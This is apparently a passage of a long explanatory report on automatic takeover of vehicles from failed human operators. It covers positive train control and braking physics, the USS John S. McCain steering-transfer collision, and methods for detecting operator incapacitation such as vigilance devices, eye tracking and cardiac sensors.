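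The machine first needs a description of the track, including the position and speed limit of each curve, the gradients, and any temporary restrictions. In the basic version of ETCS, transponders called balises, mounted between the rails, send this information to a passing train. American systems combine stored track data with radio messages. A train that has not received a message about track workers ahead may arrive at full speed, even if everything on board is working.

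The system must then locate the train. The Government Accountability Office's *Commuter Rail* (2024) describes the three main American systems, two of which find the train's position from equipment on the track and one from GPS. A train that relies on balises, which are transponders fixed to the track, measures how far it has gone since the last one, usually by counting wheel rotations. Wheels slip, so the estimate gets worse until the next balise corrects it, and a cautiously designed system allows for the train being further along than estimated.

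The computer uses the train's position to look up the current speed limit and the next lower one. It then works backwards from the start of the slower section to calculate the highest speed at each point from which the train could still slow down in time. Engineers call the result a braking curve. A driver who stays below the curve keeps control of the train and may never notice the machine. If the train gets too close to the curve, the machine sounds a warning. If the driver does not slow down enough, the machine takes control by cutting the power and applying the brakes, which is known as "penalty" braking. Depending on the system and the violation, it slows the train to a permitted speed or stops it (Congressional Research Service, *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, 2018).

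The older cab signals in Philadelphia reacted after a driver failed to obey a signal. Positive train control (PTC) predicts the violation, which matters because a train already in the curve has no room left to brake.

### How much distance the brakes need

If a train slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v*₁ to speed *v*₂, the distance it covers is

d = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2a

In Philadelphia, 106 mph is 47.4 metres per second and 50 mph is 22.4. With an illustrative braking rate of 0.9 metres per second squared, the distance is

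(47.4² − 22.4²) / (2 × 0.9) ≈ 970 metres.

Allowing five seconds for the warning, the driver's response and the build-up of the brakes adds about 240 metres, because the train is still doing 106 mph. The machine would therefore have to start its warning about 1.2 kilometres before the curve. From the legal approach speed of 80 mph, the same brakes need only about 430 metres. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so at 106 mph, a third over the limit, the train needs more than twice the distance to slow down.

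In practice PTC would have intervened earlier, while Train 188 was still accelerating, because it would have enforced the 80 mph limit before the train reached 106 mph at the curve. At Santiago, the driver braked from 195 km/h and had 220 metres to slow to 80 km/h. By the same formula, he needed about 1,360 metres.

The force that tips a train over also grows with the square of its speed. A train going round a curve of radius *r* at speed *v* accelerates sideways at v²/r, so the sideways acceleration at 106 mph was (106/50)², or about 4.5 times what it would have been at the 50 mph limit. At 98 mph, the speed at which the NTSB expected a train to derail, the ratio is 3.8, and at 80 mph it is 2.6. These ratios somewhat understate the danger because engineers usually tilt the track towards the inside of a curve. The tilt cancels a fixed amount of the sideways acceleration, so the remainder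 grows even faster with speed. At Santiago the ratio was 5.0. On a curve with a radius of 402 metres, 179 km/h means a sideways acceleration of about 6 metres per second squared, more than half that of gravity.

The braking rate is the least certain number in the calculation. Wet leaves, frost or ice can reduce it sharply, and if it halves, the braking distance doubles. A designer who wants the train to slow down in time in bad conditions must assume a low braking rate. The system will then sometimes intervene on a dry day when the driver would have braked in time.

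### Why railways could accept takeovers

Because a train moves only along its track, a machine that takes over has to control only speed, which it can do with the brakes alone. A machine that takes over an airliner has to manage height, heading and speed, and then find somewhere to land. The track's shape also sets a known speed limit at each point. Taking a 50 mph curve at 106 mph is never safe, even in an emergency, whereas an aircraft descending quickly may be in trouble or may be following a sensible emergency procedure.

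Automatic braking removes most of the problem of judging the operator. It would have saved the passengers whether the driver was asleep, confused, on the phone or trying to wreck the train, as long as he could not switch it off first.

Stopping is also usually safe. A halted train stays on the rails, the signalling system should keep other trains away from it, and nobody has to take over the driving in a hurry. A false takeover normally causes delays rather than deaths, but Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* that PTC can significantly disrupt railways when it slows or stops trains unnecessarily.

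The main alternative to automatic braking is a second person in the cab. The American drivers' union argued that this would have prevented the Philadelphia derailment. The NTSB was not convinced. It had investigated many accidents in which two qualified people in the cab both made mistakes, and the accident records were too poor to compare crews of different sizes. It thought PTC would largely solve the problem of relying on one person, but did not settle whether a second crew member would help where PTC was missing.

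### Where automatic braking fails

A braking system can only enforce the limits that people have given it. The missing signal change at Frankford Junction and the early end of ETCS near Santiago were both planning decisions, and the equipment worked as designed. A wrong number in the track data would have the same effect, because the system would correctly calculate a braking curve for the wrong limit.

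Equipment also fails or gets switched off. American railroads must report how often PTC fails to start, malfunctions, or is "cut out" (disabled on a particular train), according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024). Regulators have to decide whether a train must stop when this happens mid-journey. Requiring it to stop means one faulty radio can block a line, but letting it continue leaves the driver without automatic protection, possibly after years of having it as a backup.

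A stopped train is not always safe. Tunnels and viaducts make up nearly 60% of the line where the Santiago train crashed, so a train halted at a random point there would probably be in a tunnel or on a viaduct. This hardly matters if the train can leave after a few minutes. But if it is on fire in a tunnel, passengers may have to walk out through smoke, and it would have been better to keep going until the train reached open air. Stopped trains can also be hit. On 2 March 2024, a moving train in the United States struck a standing one, and the derailed cars landed in the path of a third train on the next track.

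### The American mandate and its delays

The NTSB had been calling for such systems for more than 40 years by the time it reported on Philadelphia. Congress in 2008 required positive train control (PTC) by 31 December 2015. The law covers main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger trains, and the busier main lines of the largest freight railroads if those lines carry certain hazardous materials, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

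In September 2015, almost four months before the deadline, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish introducing positive train control one to five years late. Congress then moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and let railroads that met certain conditions have until the end of 2020. Only four railroads had reported finishing by the end of 2018, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2019). The system came into operation on the last lines on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline.

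Part of the delay was technical. Railroads had to develop and install more than 20 major components, many of them new, and fit them to existing signalling. Each locomotive also had to work with the PTC system of every railroad whose track it used. This matters especially to Amtrak, which runs 72% of its train miles on other companies' track.

On 18 December 2017, Amtrak train 501 took a 30 mph curve at DuPont, Washington, at 78 mph and derailed, killing three passengers (National Transportation Safety Board, *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment*, 2019). The NTSB counted 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018 that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented.

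Federal support paid for some of the work, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2021) put it at roughly $3.4 billion since 2008. Of the 17 commuter railways that gave the Government Accountability Office complete estimates, the typical one spent about 4% of its operating budget to run PTC in the 2022 financial year, and the highest spent 12%. Fifteen of them expected these costs to rise. The percentages are approximate because the railways had trouble separating PTC from their other spending.

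PTC now covers all 57,536 route miles that the law requires. That is about 41% of the length of the American freight network, which is 140,000 miles according to the Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* (2026), though the comparison is rough because some PTC routes carry only passengers. A great deal of track still depends on the driver, and the NTSB wanted trains there to have at least a display showing the driver where the train is and what lies ahead. In Canada, the transport safety board was still pressing for PTC in 2026 after a near-collision, according to Progressive Railroading's *Canada board continues push for PTC following near-collision*.

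### Accidents since PTC was completed

There is good reason to think PTC prevents derailments like the one in Philadelphia, because the physics is simple and the equipment provides the automatic braking that was missing there. It is harder to show how many accidents it has prevented. *Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* credits it with helping to reduce the most catastrophic kinds since late 2020. But 22 preventable accidents in about a decade is roughly two a year, too few to have much effect on general accident statistics.

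Those statistics have improved for other reasons as well. The Association of American Railroads, which represents freight companies, reports that accidents caused by human factors fell by 19.7% in 2025. PTC had already been running on all required lines for four years, so its introduction cannot explain such a sudden drop. Accidents on main lines, where PTC mostly operates, fell by only 2.8%, which suggests much of the improvement happened in yards and on sidings.

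More direct evidence comes from the railroads' quarterly reports to the regulator, which give the number of times PTC braked a train and can reasonably be assumed to have prevented an accident. A Federal Railroad Administration rule (2025) removed a duplicate reporting requirement but kept these reports. The counts need careful reading because someone has to judge what the driver would have done next. The same entry can describe a driver who was two seconds late to brake or one who had fallen asleep.

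The gaps in positive train control (PTC) are clearest with slow trains. When a train enters track that may be occupied, American rules often require "restricted speed", which means the crew must be able to stop within half the distance they can see and may never exceed 20 mph. PTC cannot measure how far the crew can see, so it generally enforces only the 20 mph limit. At restricted speed, it also does not detect standing equipment or a wrongly set switch.

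In September 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* listed seven collisions since February 2024 in which crews appeared to have broken these rules. The agency's preliminary investigations found that excessive reliance on PTC was often among the causes. Some crews had apparently treated the speed PTC allowed as safe, although it could be far too fast on a curve or in fog. Five of the collisions happened at 20 mph or less, where a system that enforced only the upper limit would not have braked. The other two happened at 27 and 30 mph, so PTC on those trains was either not enforcing the limit or not operating in this mode.

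Seven cases cannot show whether crews are less careful with PTC than without it, because trains also collided at restricted speed before PTC existed. The regulator still took the possibility seriously enough to recommend more testing of crews on occupied track, including checks of onboard video, and training that stresses how far crews can see rather than the speed PTC allows.

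## The destroyer John S. McCain and control on a ship's bridge

A ship has no track to fix its route, and no single speed is always safe or unsafe at a given point on the sea. Someone has to judge where the surrounding ships are going, and on a warship many people share that work. Fourteen people were on the bridge of USS John S. McCain when it collided with the tanker Alnic MC on 21 August 2017. They no longer knew which console was steering the ship, and they had a little over three minutes to work it out. None of them had collapsed or meant any harm.

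### How the destroyer turned into the tanker

Before dawn the destroyer was heading south-west towards Singapore at 20 knots, overtaking slower ships in one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world. It passed some at a distance of only 600 yards, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. Alnic MC was in the same lane, travelling at 9.6 knots and carrying about 12,000 tonnes of fuel oil. A current was pushing the destroyer to the left, so the helmsman held between one and four degrees of right rudder to keep it straight.

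At about 05:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and work the throttles at the same time. He ordered that steering stay at the helmsman's console, called the helm, and that the throttles move to the console next to it, the lee helm. At 05:20:39, while the crew were making this change, the steering moved to the lee helm as well. Nobody had ordered this or noticed it happen. The NTSB thinks someone at the lee helm probably took the steering by mistake.

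The transfer centred the rudder. Without the few degrees of right rudder that had kept it straight, the ship began to turn left, and the helmsman could not correct this from his console. He reported that he had lost steering. The officers believed him, announced an emergency and sent sailors to aft steering, a backup station away from the bridge. They also switched to the spare steering units, which made no difference because the original ones were working.

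The throttles then made the turn worse. The destroyer has two propellers, and the crew had to transfer each throttle separately. The two throttles are normally "ganged", or linked, so that moving one moves both, but this time they were not. When the captain ordered 10 knots at 05:22:05, the lee helmsman slowed only the port (left) propeller, reducing its ordered speed to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard (right) one stayed at 87. A ship turns left when its right propeller pushes harder, and in about a minute the rate of turn doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 degrees per second. The executive officer, the second in command, noticed that the ship was not slowing as expected. The captain responded by ordering 5 knots, but another 39 seconds passed before the lee helmsman matched the throttles.

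In the last minute, control of the steering changed three more times. The Navy's timeline shows which station held each control:

| Time | Steering | Port throttle | Starboard throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 05:20:39 | Helm | Helm | Helm |
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | Helm | Helm |
| 05:20:47 | Lee helm | Lee helm | Helm |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | Lee helm | Lee helm |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering | Lee helm | Lee helm |
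| 05:23:16 | Helm | Lee helm | Lee helm |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering | Lee helm | Lee helm |

The U.S. Navy calls the last change the fifth transfer of steering, although its timeline lists only four. While aft steering had control, the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left, towards the tanker. According to the Navy, the sailor there had taken over without checking the rudder angle set on his console. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau describes the movement as a deliberate steering test in *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). The NTSB agrees with the Navy that it was inadvertent, and found that it delayed the turn away from the tanker.

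By 05:23:44 right rudder had almost stopped the turn. Fourteen seconds later the tanker's bow hit the destroyer's left side and opened a hole 28 feet across. The ten sailors who died were all in one sleeping compartment.

### The consoles and the people using them

The crew could steer from five stations, and the steering mode determined how easily one station could take control from another. The usual computer-assisted mode has a safeguard that helps prevent accidental transfers. At 04:36, the captain had ordered backup manual mode, which uses analogue circuits instead of the steering computer and lets any station take control without the agreement of the one that has it. A captain might prefer this mode in heavy traffic because fewer things can fail between the wheel and the rudder, but it also made it easier for the McCain's crew to transfer control by accident.

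The crew could have undone the mistake by pressing a large red button on the bridge console, labelled as an emergency override to manual, which would have returned the steering to the helm. Nobody pressed it. The crew believed that it sent the steering to the aft station, according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*. They may have confused it with a button of the same name that, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, lets aft steering take control. The NTSB concluded that pressing the bridge button when the steering seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision.

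The touchscreens also made the throttle error harder to notice. With a pair of levers, a sailor can feel that one is well ahead of the other. The screen "deprived the lee helmsman of tactile feedback", according to the NTSB report quoted in Schogol's *Navy Putting Physical Throttles on Destroyers* (2019). ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that sailors had to use an on-screen button to link ("gang") the throttles, and that the consoles and their software differed from ship to ship.

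Several of the sailors who handled the steering were on loan from USS Antietam, which had a different steering system, and their training had not made up for the difference. The senior officer responsible for training standards also did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain it.

The crew were also very tired. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept at all that night. Tired people are slower to question false information, and here it came from a colleague who sincerely reported that the steering had failed. No senior officer checked whether the report was true.

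### Where the two investigations put the blame

The Navy's 2017 report and the NTSB's 2019 report largely agree on what happened but emphasise different causes. The Navy attributed the collision mainly to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", as quoted in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). It was most critical of the captain, who had delayed calling the "sea and anchor detail", a larger team with special qualifications for narrow waters, until 06:00, 40 minutes after the ship entered the busy channel. The navigator, operations officer and executive officer had all advised him to call it earlier. The Navy thinks a collision would have been unlikely if he had, though it says no single person was fully responsible.

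The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. It lists the crew's mistakes and the backup manual mode as contributing factors. The NTSB also found that the design of the touchscreen system made the operators' errors more likely.

The Navy has a good argument about the timing. When the sea and anchor detail is on watch, the lee helm normally has the throttles already, so the crew would have split the controls before they were alongside other ships. But a captain cannot easily make up for a training programme whose supervisors do not understand the equipment. The Navy's investigators also found that the bridge system's "known vulnerabilities" had not been clearly communicated to crews, according to a ProPublica investigation republished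 by gCaptain. A captain can hardly guard against a weakness he has not been told about, so this finding supports the NTSB's emphasis.

### The return to levers

Before 2017 the Navy had planned to phase out traditional controls in favour of touchscreens, but it changed its mind after surveying its crews. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's ship programmes, summed up their answers as "Just give us the throttles that we can use" (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). He said the helm controls had become "overly complex", partly because no Navy specification covered bridge design and shipbuilders had a lot of say in it.

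The new levers work alongside the touchscreens. Anyone on the bridge can see whether the levers are level, and a mechanical lock can hold them together. With such levers, the McCain's executive officer might have seen at once why the ship was not slowing properly. They would not have prevented the steering transfer that started the emergency. For that problem, the NTSB recommended using computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, writing down the procedure for every transfer, and requiring helmsmen to show they can carry it out.

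The levers reached the fleet slowly. The Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) reports that in May 2023 sailors from USS Fitzgerald were practising ashore on a system they expected to receive the following year. The Fitzgerald, also a destroyer, had its own fatal collision two months before the McCain's. The Navy has since begun giving destroyers common steering and propulsion software, originally developed for aircraft carriers. The first crew to train on it came from USS Delbert D. Black, according to *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025). If the software makes consoles more alike, a sailor borrowed from another ship should have less to relearn.

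### Whether a machine should have taken over

The crew of the McCain were failing to operate the ship properly, and fatigue would not have slowed a machine as it slowed them. But the machine would have needed to notice the problem, find a safe way out of the traffic and take over the steering without confusing the crew further.

The crew's first mistake would have been the easiest to detect. The steering system already registered which station had control, and the helmsman was presumably turning a wheel that had no effect. A prominent message on his console that the lee helm had the steering might have ended the emergency in seconds, and such a warning requires no judgement about other ships. A warning about the unequal throttles would also have helped, but the machine should not simply have evened them out, because crews sometimes run the propellers at different speeds to turn a ship.

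Detecting the coming collision would have been much harder. When the helmsman reported the loss of steering, the tanker was 582 yards away, about the distance at which the destroyer had been deliberately overtaking other ships. An alarm based on distance alone would have gone off repeatedly that morning. Ships therefore calculate how close another vessel will come if both hold their course and speed. Five seconds before the impact, the tanker's chart display still predicted that the destroyer would come no closer than 0.18 nautical miles, or about 330 metres, because the calculation assumed a straight course and the destroyer had been turning.

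A better machine would have included the turn in its prediction, but even this might not have shown a collision at first. At 05:21 the tanker was about 65 degrees to the left of the destroyer's bow, which put the sideways gap between their paths at about 480 metres. A ship moving at speed *v* and turning at a steady rate *ω* travels sideways in time *t* by roughly

y ≈ ½vωt²

The destroyer was doing 9.6 metres per second and turning at 0.26 degrees (0.0045 radians) per second. At those rates it would have crossed the gap in about 150 seconds and, allowing for the tanker's movement, been roughly 350 metres in front of the tanker. The ships were 154 and 183 metres long and would have taken up some of that distance, so this would have been a dangerous near miss. The actual outcome was worse because the destroyer slowed and turned more sharply. A machine could not have predicted at 05:21 that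 the crew would mismatch the throttles a minute later.

A machine on the destroyer would also have had poor information about the traffic. One of the ship's surface radars was broken, and at about 04:36 the crew had switched off automatic tracking on another to track ships by hand. Supervisors described the display of ships' radio-reported positions as cluttered and "useless". The destroyer was not transmitting its own position over that system, so a collision-avoidance machine on the tanker would have needed radar or cameras to track it.

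### Finding a safe manoeuvre

The ship needed a more drastic response as the minutes passed. At 05:21 a few degrees of right rudder, which the helmsman had been using before he lost control, would have kept it on course. Until about 30 seconds before the collision, the crew could still have cleared the tanker's bow by putting the engines full astern and using 35 degrees of right rudder, according to the NTSB findings reported in Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’*. They ordered 15 degrees and a lower speed, which suggests that they did not realise how close the tanker was.

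Slowing down reduced the force of the impact but also kept the destroyer in front of the tanker for longer, whereas for a train it is usually the right response. Stopping completely would also have been risky, because the cargo ship Guang Zhou Wan, which the destroyer had just overtaken, was coming up behind at about 11 knots. A third vessel, Hyundai Global, was overtaking the tanker on its other side at 15 knots. The result of any turn would have depended on where all these ships would be a minute later, and their captains would have been reacting to the turn.

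The tanker could not easily have prevented the collision either. Its master called the destroyer by radio at 05:21:17 and got no answer. He would have had to act at least 80 seconds before the impact to avoid it, but 55 seconds before the impact the destroyer still looked as if it would pass in front. The destroyer was also overtaking the tanker, and an overtaken ship should normally hold its course and speed so that the other ship can predict where it will be. A machine that turned the tanker away early, with Guang Zhou Wan close on its right, would have broken that rule in response to a slight change in the destroyer's heading.

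### How another transfer could have made things worse

If a machine on the destroyer had taken over the steering, the sailors at the consoles would again have found that their controls did nothing. They already believed the steering had failed, so they would probably have tried to take it back. In backup manual mode any station could take control, so the machine and the crew might have exchanged it several times while the tanker approached. Only a lockout would have prevented this, and it would also have stopped a crew member who had understood the mistake from correcting it.

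Each transfer of steering could also move the rudder. It moved to the centre when the lee helm took over and, in the Navy's account, later swung left because of the setting on the aft console. Both movements turned the ship towards the tanker. A safer design would keep the rudder where it was until someone at the new station deliberately moved it. Any system meant to take over from a crew would need the same feature, both when it takes control and when it hands the ship back.

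A machine could have done the most good in the first twenty seconds by showing everyone which station controlled the steering. After that, the case for a takeover weakened, because the machine would have had to choose an emergency manoeuvre in dense traffic with incomplete tracking and fourteen people working against it. In the last half-minute, a collision was close to certain and a full-power turn to the right was unlikely to make things worse, so a takeover limited to that moment is easier to defend. The machine would still have had to recognise the moment correctly and take control of both the rudder and the engines within seconds.

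### Dangers a warship must accept

A warship's captain may have good reason to do things that would look reckless on a merchant ship. The warship may need to pass close to a hostile vessel, turn sharply in formation to avoid a torpedo, refuel while sailing alongside a supply ship, or hide its position. A machine that steered away from every close approach would be dangerous in battle and a nuisance in exercises, and an enemy who understood its rules could use decoys to make it steer the ship off course.

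Navies already let crews switch off some automatic protections. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes a "battle short" switch that keeps a computer running even when it overheats. The switch bypasses a protective circuit that would normally cut the power, because losing the computer in combat could be worse than damaging it. On some computers, a horn still warns of the heat.

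An automatic steering takeover on a warship would need something similar, along with a rule about who may use it, since the Navy holds the commanding officer absolutely responsible for the ship. But a captain can also use an override on ordinary days, even if it was intended for combat. The McCain was on a routine port visit when its captain chose the backup steering mode, which removed a safeguard that would have been useful in the traffic off Singapore. Designers could require the crew to renew a bypass periodically or show clearly on every console that it is active. A captain could still choose it, but the rest of the bridge crew would know what protection they had lost.

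### Merchant ships and sleeping watchkeepers

Merchant ships have far fewer people on the bridge, and at night an officer may be alone there, so a sleeping watchkeeper is a more common worry than a confused team. The usual safeguard is a bridge navigational watch alarm, which alerts the crew but does not control the rudder or engine. International rules require one on passenger ships and on cargo ships of 150 gross tonnage or more. The officer has to reset it at a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer does not, a light comes on, and within 15 seconds an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds an alarm goes off in the captain's or a backup officer's quarters, and if nobody responds, the system later alerts other crew members.

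This alarm would not have helped on the McCain, because everyone was awake. The emergency also lasted only 3 minutes and 19 seconds, so on most settings the first timer would not have run out.

The watch alarm is better suited to cases where the officer on watch is absent or unresponsive, but it has to be switched on. In October 2017 the cargo ship Ruyter ran aground on Rathlin Island, off Northern Ireland, after its master had left the bridge unattended. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the watch alarm had been switched off. In May 2025 the container ship NCL Salten ran aground in the Trondheim Fjord, a few metres from a house, and the officer on watch told Norwegian police that he had fallen asleep.

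The case for a takeover is stronger in groundings like these than in the McCain collision. The coast does not move and its position is on the electronic chart, so if a ship is heading for it and nobody answers the alarms, something is fairly clearly wrong. A machine could slow the ship well before it reached shallow water and keep calling for help. It would still need to check for traffic, and a large ship left without power can drift ashore, so stopping is safe only if there is enough room and someone arrives in time.

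Machines can already steer a ship around other vessels. In 2022 Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai, reported that its navigation system had steered the gas carrier Prism Courage for about half of a voyage from Texas to South Korea, avoiding other ships on the way. The crew had switched the system on and could supervise it, so it was not taking control from anyone when it turned to avoid a ship. Overriding an officer who was steering by hand would be a much bigger step, and the international rules that require a watch alarm do not require a system that can do this.

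## How a machine can tell that the operator has failed

A ship's watch alarm tests only whether somebody presses a button in time, and the crew of the USS John S. McCain would have passed that test up to the moment of the collision. A machine that takes control needs better evidence that the operator has failed. This evidence can come from how the operator uses the controls, the operator's physical state, the vehicle's path and how other people react.

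### Pedals, buttons and ordinary controls

A dead-man's device is a pedal or handle that a train driver must hold in position. If the driver lets go, the train brakes at once. The device reacts faster than any other driver monitor, but only if a collapsing driver releases it.

On 31 January 2003 a passenger train left Waterfall, south of Sydney, with 49 people aboard. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found that the driver, who had severe heart disease, had very probably become incapacitated soon afterwards, with the train at full power. The train had a pedal that applied the brakes if the driver pressed it too lightly or too hard, but the train kept accelerating. About a minute and a half after leaving the station, it overturned at roughly 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. The driver and six passengers died.

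The driver weighed about 118 kg, and the weight of his legs had probably held the pedal down. Investigators measured the forces on this train and five others. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but keeping it there took only 39 to 54, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight pretended to collapse in a simulator, and their legs alone could keep the pedal in place. Tests on a moving train confirmed this. An instructor had reported the flaw in 1988, and in 1991 the manufacturer conceded that a driver heavier than 115 kg could theoretically hold the pedal down this way.

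Healthy drivers also defeated the pedal by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 carriages they sampled, though maintenance staff may have made some of them.

An alerter, also called a vigilance device, requires the driver to act repeatedly instead of applying steady pressure. If the driver does nothing for a set time, a light comes on, then an alarm sounds, then the train brakes. The Waterfall driver probably last touched the controls about 68 seconds before the train reached the signal near the crash site. An expert report concluded that an alerter like those on some other Sydney trains would have braked the train in time. The margin was small, because only the more advanced alerters, which respond to the driver's actions and the train's speed, could complete the cycle in under a minute.

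A shorter cycle would detect a collapse sooner but would also interrupt healthy drivers more often. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) lists strain injuries and automatic responses among the known problems with such devices. A driver who presses the button out of habit may be barely awake. A distracted or mistaken driver can also respond on time, as the Santiago driver did by working his pedal throughout the phone call.

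Machines can also monitor how the operator uses the ordinary controls. Some cars look for signs of drowsiness in how the driver steers and keeps to the lane. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor measures the time since a pilot last used certain switches or the radio, and eventually displays the message PILOT RESPONSE. Airbus was developing a similar monitor in the early 2000s. A study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that control inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably, and suggested adding eye measurements.

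A machine that only counted control inputs might classify a healthy pilot as incapacitated, because a pilot may have nothing to do for long stretches of the cruise. It might also have classified the Lufthansa co-pilot as active, because he had a seizure and produced plenty of control inputs.

### Eyes, heart and brain

A camera can track eyelids, gaze and head position without touching the operator, so it is useful for detecting sleep and distraction. Closed eyes are also the sign that people notice most. In a survey of 6,300 European pilots by Rutten and colleagues, 3,369 said they had seen closed eyes when judging whether a colleague was fit to fly. Sunglasses and changing light can disturb the camera's measurements, and a fixed camera cannot track the eyes when the operator turns away.

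Software cannot tell a blink from sleep in a single image, so it has to wait. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) describes a system that recognises 17 kinds of driver behaviour and raises an alert only if the behaviour persists. It processes about 16 images a second on a small, cheap computer, so two seconds of closed eyes would fill about 32 images. Two seconds is a reasonable wait for detecting sleep, but a car at 120 km/h travels 67 metres in that time.

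Heart sensors have a clearer target, because someone whose heart has stopped cannot drive. Their measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers produced the cardiac arrests. One commercial smartwatch detected only 53% to 72% of arrests simulated by healthy volunteers and stunt performers. *Just in time* (Somani and Rogers, 2024) reports that an algorithm tested on arrests induced in heart patients detected 98% of them, with a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it gave no alert in 99.9% of the periods without an arrest.

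Edgar, Jansen and colleagues then tested a wristband that measures the pulse by shining light into the skin on real cardiac arrests (*Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment*, 2026). The 44 participants were intensive-care patients whose doctors were withdrawing life support. The researchers adjusted the wristband's detection algorithm using data from 21 patients and tested it on the other 23. It detected all 23 arrests and gave one false alert in about 170 hours of recordings. With so few patients, the true detection rate could be as low as 82%.

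These were real arrests, but the patients were lying in bed, while a driver's wrists move constantly. The scoring was also lenient for this purpose, since an alert counted as correct if it came between 15 minutes before the pulse disappeared and two minutes after. That window makes sense for patients whose blood pressure falls gradually, but an alert two minutes after the pulse disappeared would have been too late at Waterfall.

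A pulse sensor would also miss most other kinds of incapacitation, including sleep and many seizures. Electrodes on the scalp can distinguish concentration from dozing, and might detect mistakes. *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (2025) reports 87.8% accuracy in detecting pilots' errors from brain signals in flight. The result is preliminary, and a system that gets about one classification in eight wrong could not safely trigger a takeover by itself. It would also have to work on people who do not realise they have made a mistake, like the train driver in Philadelphia.

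With all these sensors, faster detection means more false alarms. In 2024 Rutten and colleagues thought that a pilot would have to be asleep or dead for several minutes before an algorithm could report it reliably. The wristband results suggest this estimate is now too pessimistic for cardiac arrest, at least in people who are lying still. European data protection and medical confidentiality laws may also prevent airlines from monitoring pilots' vital signs at all.

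### The vehicle's path

Automatic train braking acts when it predicts a derailment, so it does not need to assess the driver's condition. A machine on a ship or an aircraft can likewise predict a collision from the vehicle's path, whatever has gone wrong with the operator.

Such a prediction is better evidence of failure than a broken rule. In the eight days up to the Waterfall accident, 209 trains ran over the approach to the curve, where the limit was never higher than 75 km/h. Twenty-six of them averaged more than that before their drivers slowed down for the curve. A machine that treated speeding as proof of failure would have taken control of about one train in eight. By calculating the braking distance instead, it could have waited until a train had barely enough track left to slow down. At the braking rate used earlier for Philadelphia, slowing from 117 to 60 km/h takes about 430 metres.

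Leaving the planned route is weaker evidence. A pilot may turn to avoid a storm, or a controller may have just approved a new altitude by radio. The machine would need information about such changes, or would have to wait until the new path led towards terrain or another aircraft.

If a machine waits for evidence that the operator has failed, that evidence can come too late. The terrain warning on the Germanwings flight began 25 seconds before impact, and the tanker's display still predicted a miss five seconds before the McCain collision. An aircraft whose pilot has died can also stay on a safe path for hours with the autopilot engaged, so a machine that monitors only the path would detect nothing wrong until the aircraft needed a pilot.

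Sometimes a machine can act before the operator fails. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure above 35,000 feet, pilots have about 15 seconds to put on their oxygen masks. According to Rutten and colleagues, Airbus, Dassault and Garmin have built systems that monitor cabin pressure and start an emergency descent automatically. Low pressure is dangerous enough to justify descending even if the pilots are still conscious.

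### Colleagues, passengers and controllers

Airline pilots learn a "two communication rule" for detecting a colleague's incapacitation. They should suspect it if the colleague twice fails to respond properly when spoken to, or fails once when the aircraft has also departed significantly from its normal flight profile. A machine could likewise act sooner on a missed response when the flight path is also wrong.

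Even a trained colleague needs time to notice that a pilot is incapacitated. In a 1971 study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, pilots simulated subtle incapacitation, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, with an average of 90 seconds. The flydubai aircraft lost half its height in about that time.

Colleagues also have to be willing to act. The guard in the rear cab of the Waterfall train had an emergency brake but did not use it. He had not been trained to recognise a speeding train, and some junior guards told investigators that they were reluctant to challenge drivers. Speeding was also so common on that stretch that it may not have alarmed him.

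Many of the Waterfall passengers noticed that the train was going much faster than usual. An emergency button could have let them alert a machine within seconds. But passengers can panic or press a button maliciously, and on an airliner they cannot see the pilots, so the machine should check a button press against the vehicle's path or the operator's response before taking over. A passenger sitting beside an unconscious pilot in a small aircraft is a much better witness.

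An air traffic controller can notice that a pilot has stopped answering, but this takes several calls, and a healthy pilot may be on the wrong frequency. The controller would also need a way to send the warning to the aircraft.

### European research on flying with fewer pilots

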